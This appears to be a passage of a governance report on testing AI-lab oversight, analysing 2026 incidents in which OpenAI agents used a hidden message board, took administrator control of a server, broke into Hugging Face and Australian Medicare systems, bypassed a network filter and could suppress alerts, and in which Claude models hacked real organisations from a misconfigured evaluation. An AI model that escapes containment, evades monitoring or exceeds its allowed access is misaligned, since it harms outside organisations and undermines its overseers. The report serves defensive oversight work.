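At least one drill should start with a monitor that has stopped sending alerts. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

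### Where warnings go

The tester picks 20 warnings, including automatic alerts, staff reports and messages from outside evaluators. For each one, she finds out who noticed the problem, whom they told, who decided what to do, and how long each step took. She records a failure if nobody entitled to decide on a serious warning did so, even if no harm followed. She also records a failure if nobody approved a restart. Doing nothing can be the right decision, but the record should give a reason that the tester can compare with later events.

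This test covers only warnings that somebody recorded. A company that has switched off its monitors, or whose staff have stopped reporting problems, could get a perfect result. The tester should also track the number of warnings and investigate if it drops suddenly after a reorganisation.

### Incomplete tests and pressure on evaluators

To count launches with incomplete tests, the tester compares the date of each approval, including approvals for internal use, with the dates on which evaluators finished the required tests. One missing test is a failure unless the person entitled to waive it did so in writing before the approval. A rising number of waivers suggests that the evaluators have too little time.

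Managers can lower the share of launches with incomplete tests without improving the testing. They can shorten the list of required tests, so the tester should use the list from before the reorganisation. They can also dilute the share by launching more small updates. Suppose two of eight launches had incomplete tests before the reorganisation and two of sixteen did afterwards. The share has halved to 12.5%, but if the extra eight launches were all minor updates, the major models are no better tested than before.

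In the confidential survey, an outside firm asks evaluators whether anyone has pressed them to soften, delay or drop a finding, and whether they complied. One credible report of an altered result justifies an investigation. The firm should report only totals, though in a small team even totals may identify someone. A board member also has to be responsible for acting on the answers, because having them is not enough. Boeing had its survey results on undue pressure almost two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

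Departures can make the results look better. If four of 12 evaluators report pressure, three of those four resign, and their replacements have not yet experienced any, the share reporting pressure falls from 33% to 8%. The tester therefore also interviews people who have left. Fear can also make the results look better. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, some of their colleagues might be reluctant to answer even an anonymous survey, so a low response rate would be a warning sign.

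### The Hugging Face incident

Outsiders can apply part of the warning test to the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI published a dated technical report on it in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
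| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline and added restrictions |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Began an investigation |
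| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about 55 days from the first sighting to the stop. Its responders knew on 27 June that agents were using a message board, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were unaware of the board during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. The warning had apparently not reached anyone beyond the on-call team.

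It is harder to tell who had the authority to act. Responders could take a server offline, and on-call staff could at least advise on whether to stop. But OpenAI doesn't say who accepted their advice to continue or who approved the restart on 7 July. It also doesn't name an owner for the test environment, which it describes as part of its research infrastructure. In its improvement plan, the company promises to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. If this still needed clarifying in late August, staff would probably have given conflicting answers in June about who could stop the evaluation.

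OpenAI also took several days to complete the stop. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. A drill timed only until the evaluations ended would have missed those last nine days. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt evaluations across the whole company.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but the alert of 27 June also reached responders, who let the evaluation continue. OpenAI could replay that alert in a drill, with the details disguised, to see whether today's staff would decide differently.

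Testing before the July reorganisation might have revealed the weakness while the people who had seen the May and June warnings were still in their old jobs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of what the agents did, but not how OpenAI's staff responded, so the timeline above relies on OpenAI's own account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting and the response after 19 July. The company's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope, and the investigators did not see its technical report before publication.

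METR also disclosed that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Six days was enough for a useful first account of the agents' behaviour, but finding out who knew what inside the company would also require interviews and internal messages.

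### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it began the review on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that had provided the test environment. When it published its account on 30 July, it had still not managed to reach one of the organisations.

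Somebody at Anthropic could evidently stop the evaluations quickly, though the company doesn't say who. The failure was in detection, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet, even though the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It now intends to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for any shared environment, because otherwise each company can assume that the other has checked the connection.

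Following a sample of warnings would not have revealed the problem, because there were no warnings. Random checks would probably have missed it too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample only a 47% chance. A company looking for something this rare has to search every run for signs of it, or test the environment before the evaluation starts, for example by trying to open a harmless outside website from the test machine.

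The count of launches with incomplete tests should therefore include evaluations, such as an evaluation of a dangerous model that was started without checking that its environment was sealed.

### The Medicare case

OpenAI took much longer to deal with a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June. The company discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

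The Australian government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had known about it for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it made the discovery. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and Anthropic took at most three days to notify the organisations it could reach. OpenAI was reviewing a great many old runs and may have needed time to work out what its agents had seen. But in late August it still had not settled who decides about notifying affected parties, so the delay could equally have come from confusion over whose job it was.

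When testers track a warning, they should continue until the company has told everyone affected. A company that stopped tracking the warning once it had made an internal decision would have recorded the Medicare case as closed while the Australian government still knew nothing about it.

### Whether oversight acted in August and September

After its August pauses and the Critical rating for Astra on 1 September, OpenAI imposed a much broader pause later that month, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.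 OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

These actions are evidence that oversight still worked, because evaluators or monitors found a problem and somebody acted on it at a commercial cost. The shelved release is probably the best evidence, since it suggests that a bad test result could still keep a finished model from the public. The Critical rating is weaker evidence that evaluators had authority, because OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It shows that evaluators could reach a serious conclusion, but the rating also advertised how capable the model was.

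It is unclear who made these decisions. The Safety and Security Committee could have ordered the stops, the chief executive could have followed advice from the Safety Advisory Group, or a few executives could have decided without either body. Each possibility has different implications for whether the formal structure survived the reorganisation. If a few executives acted alone, another stop may depend on whether they are still there.

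Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that public pressure influenced the decisions. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records of the incident. California also opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Another attack before the company's planned share sale would have been expensive and embarrassing.

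The timing supports a sceptical reading. Before the attack became public, OpenAI let the evaluation continue after one alert and resumed its hacking evaluations two days after finding a compromised server. The major pauses all came once the attack was public. But a company that had learned from an accident would have behaved the same way. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

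OpenAI doesn't seem to stop only when outsiders are watching. Kolter testified in May, before the attack, that his committee had twice formally requested a delay. Outsiders also hadn't seen the test results behind the pause on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1, so those results could hardly have led them to demand either. Outside pressure may have made executives more willing to listen, but the specific reasons for stopping seem to have come from inside the company.

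Internal records could help separate the two explanations by showing when evaluators first recommended each pause, whether executives had refused similar requests before July, and whether the legal and communications departments took part. A company should also repeat its tests once public attention has moved on, because it may behave better than usual during a period of investigations and daily news reports.

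### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It claims that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

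OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state and the company give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In the technical report, OpenAI says it found the connection on 20 July after its own security alert, although Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in four days earlier. Internal messages from those days could show how much OpenAI's own monitoring contributed to the discovery.

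The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. It could be high because OpenAI's safeguards failed unusually often, or because the company searched its records more thoroughly than its competitors did.

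California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the state may count violations differently. A court order on monitoring or stop authority would matter far more for the company's evaluators, because executives could not undo it by reorganising.

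The lawsuit could also make oversight harder in the meantime. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is now a defendant. Its members may hesitate to put criticism of the company in writing if the state could use it against them. The committee should still keep a record of what it asked for and when, since that record may be its best evidence that it did its job.

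### Signs, tests and repairs

| Condition of failure | Early sign | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is sure who can stop an activity | Staff name different people | Ask five people about each activity | Name a holder and deputy, and tell everyone on the activity |
| A decision right has disappeared with a post | The written rules mention a vacant or abolished post | Compare the decision list with the current staff list | Reassign the right before anyone approves more work |
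| Stops are slow or incomplete | Responders ask for permission, or copies turn up later | Time a drill until the last copy stops | Give on-call staff explicit authority and the tools to use it |
| Warnings don't reach decision-makers | Leaders are surprised by something responders already knew | Follow 20 warnings to a decision and to everyone affected | Send severe warnings directly to the approver and the board committee |
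| Evaluators depend on the people they assess | Findings become milder before launches | Survey evaluators and interview those who leave | Move pay, promotion and appeals outside research and product |
| The people who understood the tests have left | Nobody can explain a surprising score | Have a second evaluator rerun an old test from the instructions | Suspend reliance on the test until two people understand it |
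| There is too little time for testing | Waivers and the review backlog grow | Count launches with incomplete tests | Limit launches to what the evaluators can complete |
| Two companies each rely on the other's safeguards | Nobody can name the owner of a shared test environment | Try to reach a harmless outside website from the test machine | Make the developer responsible for the whole environment |
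| Staff are afraid to speak | Reports and survey responses fall after a dismissal | Compare the number of reports with the baseline | Give written permission to share, and have an outsider review dismissals |
| Oversight acts only under public pressure | Every stop follows bad publicity | Compare decisions made before and after outsiders knew of a problem | Have the board committee publish a count of its interventions and repeat the tests in quiet periods |
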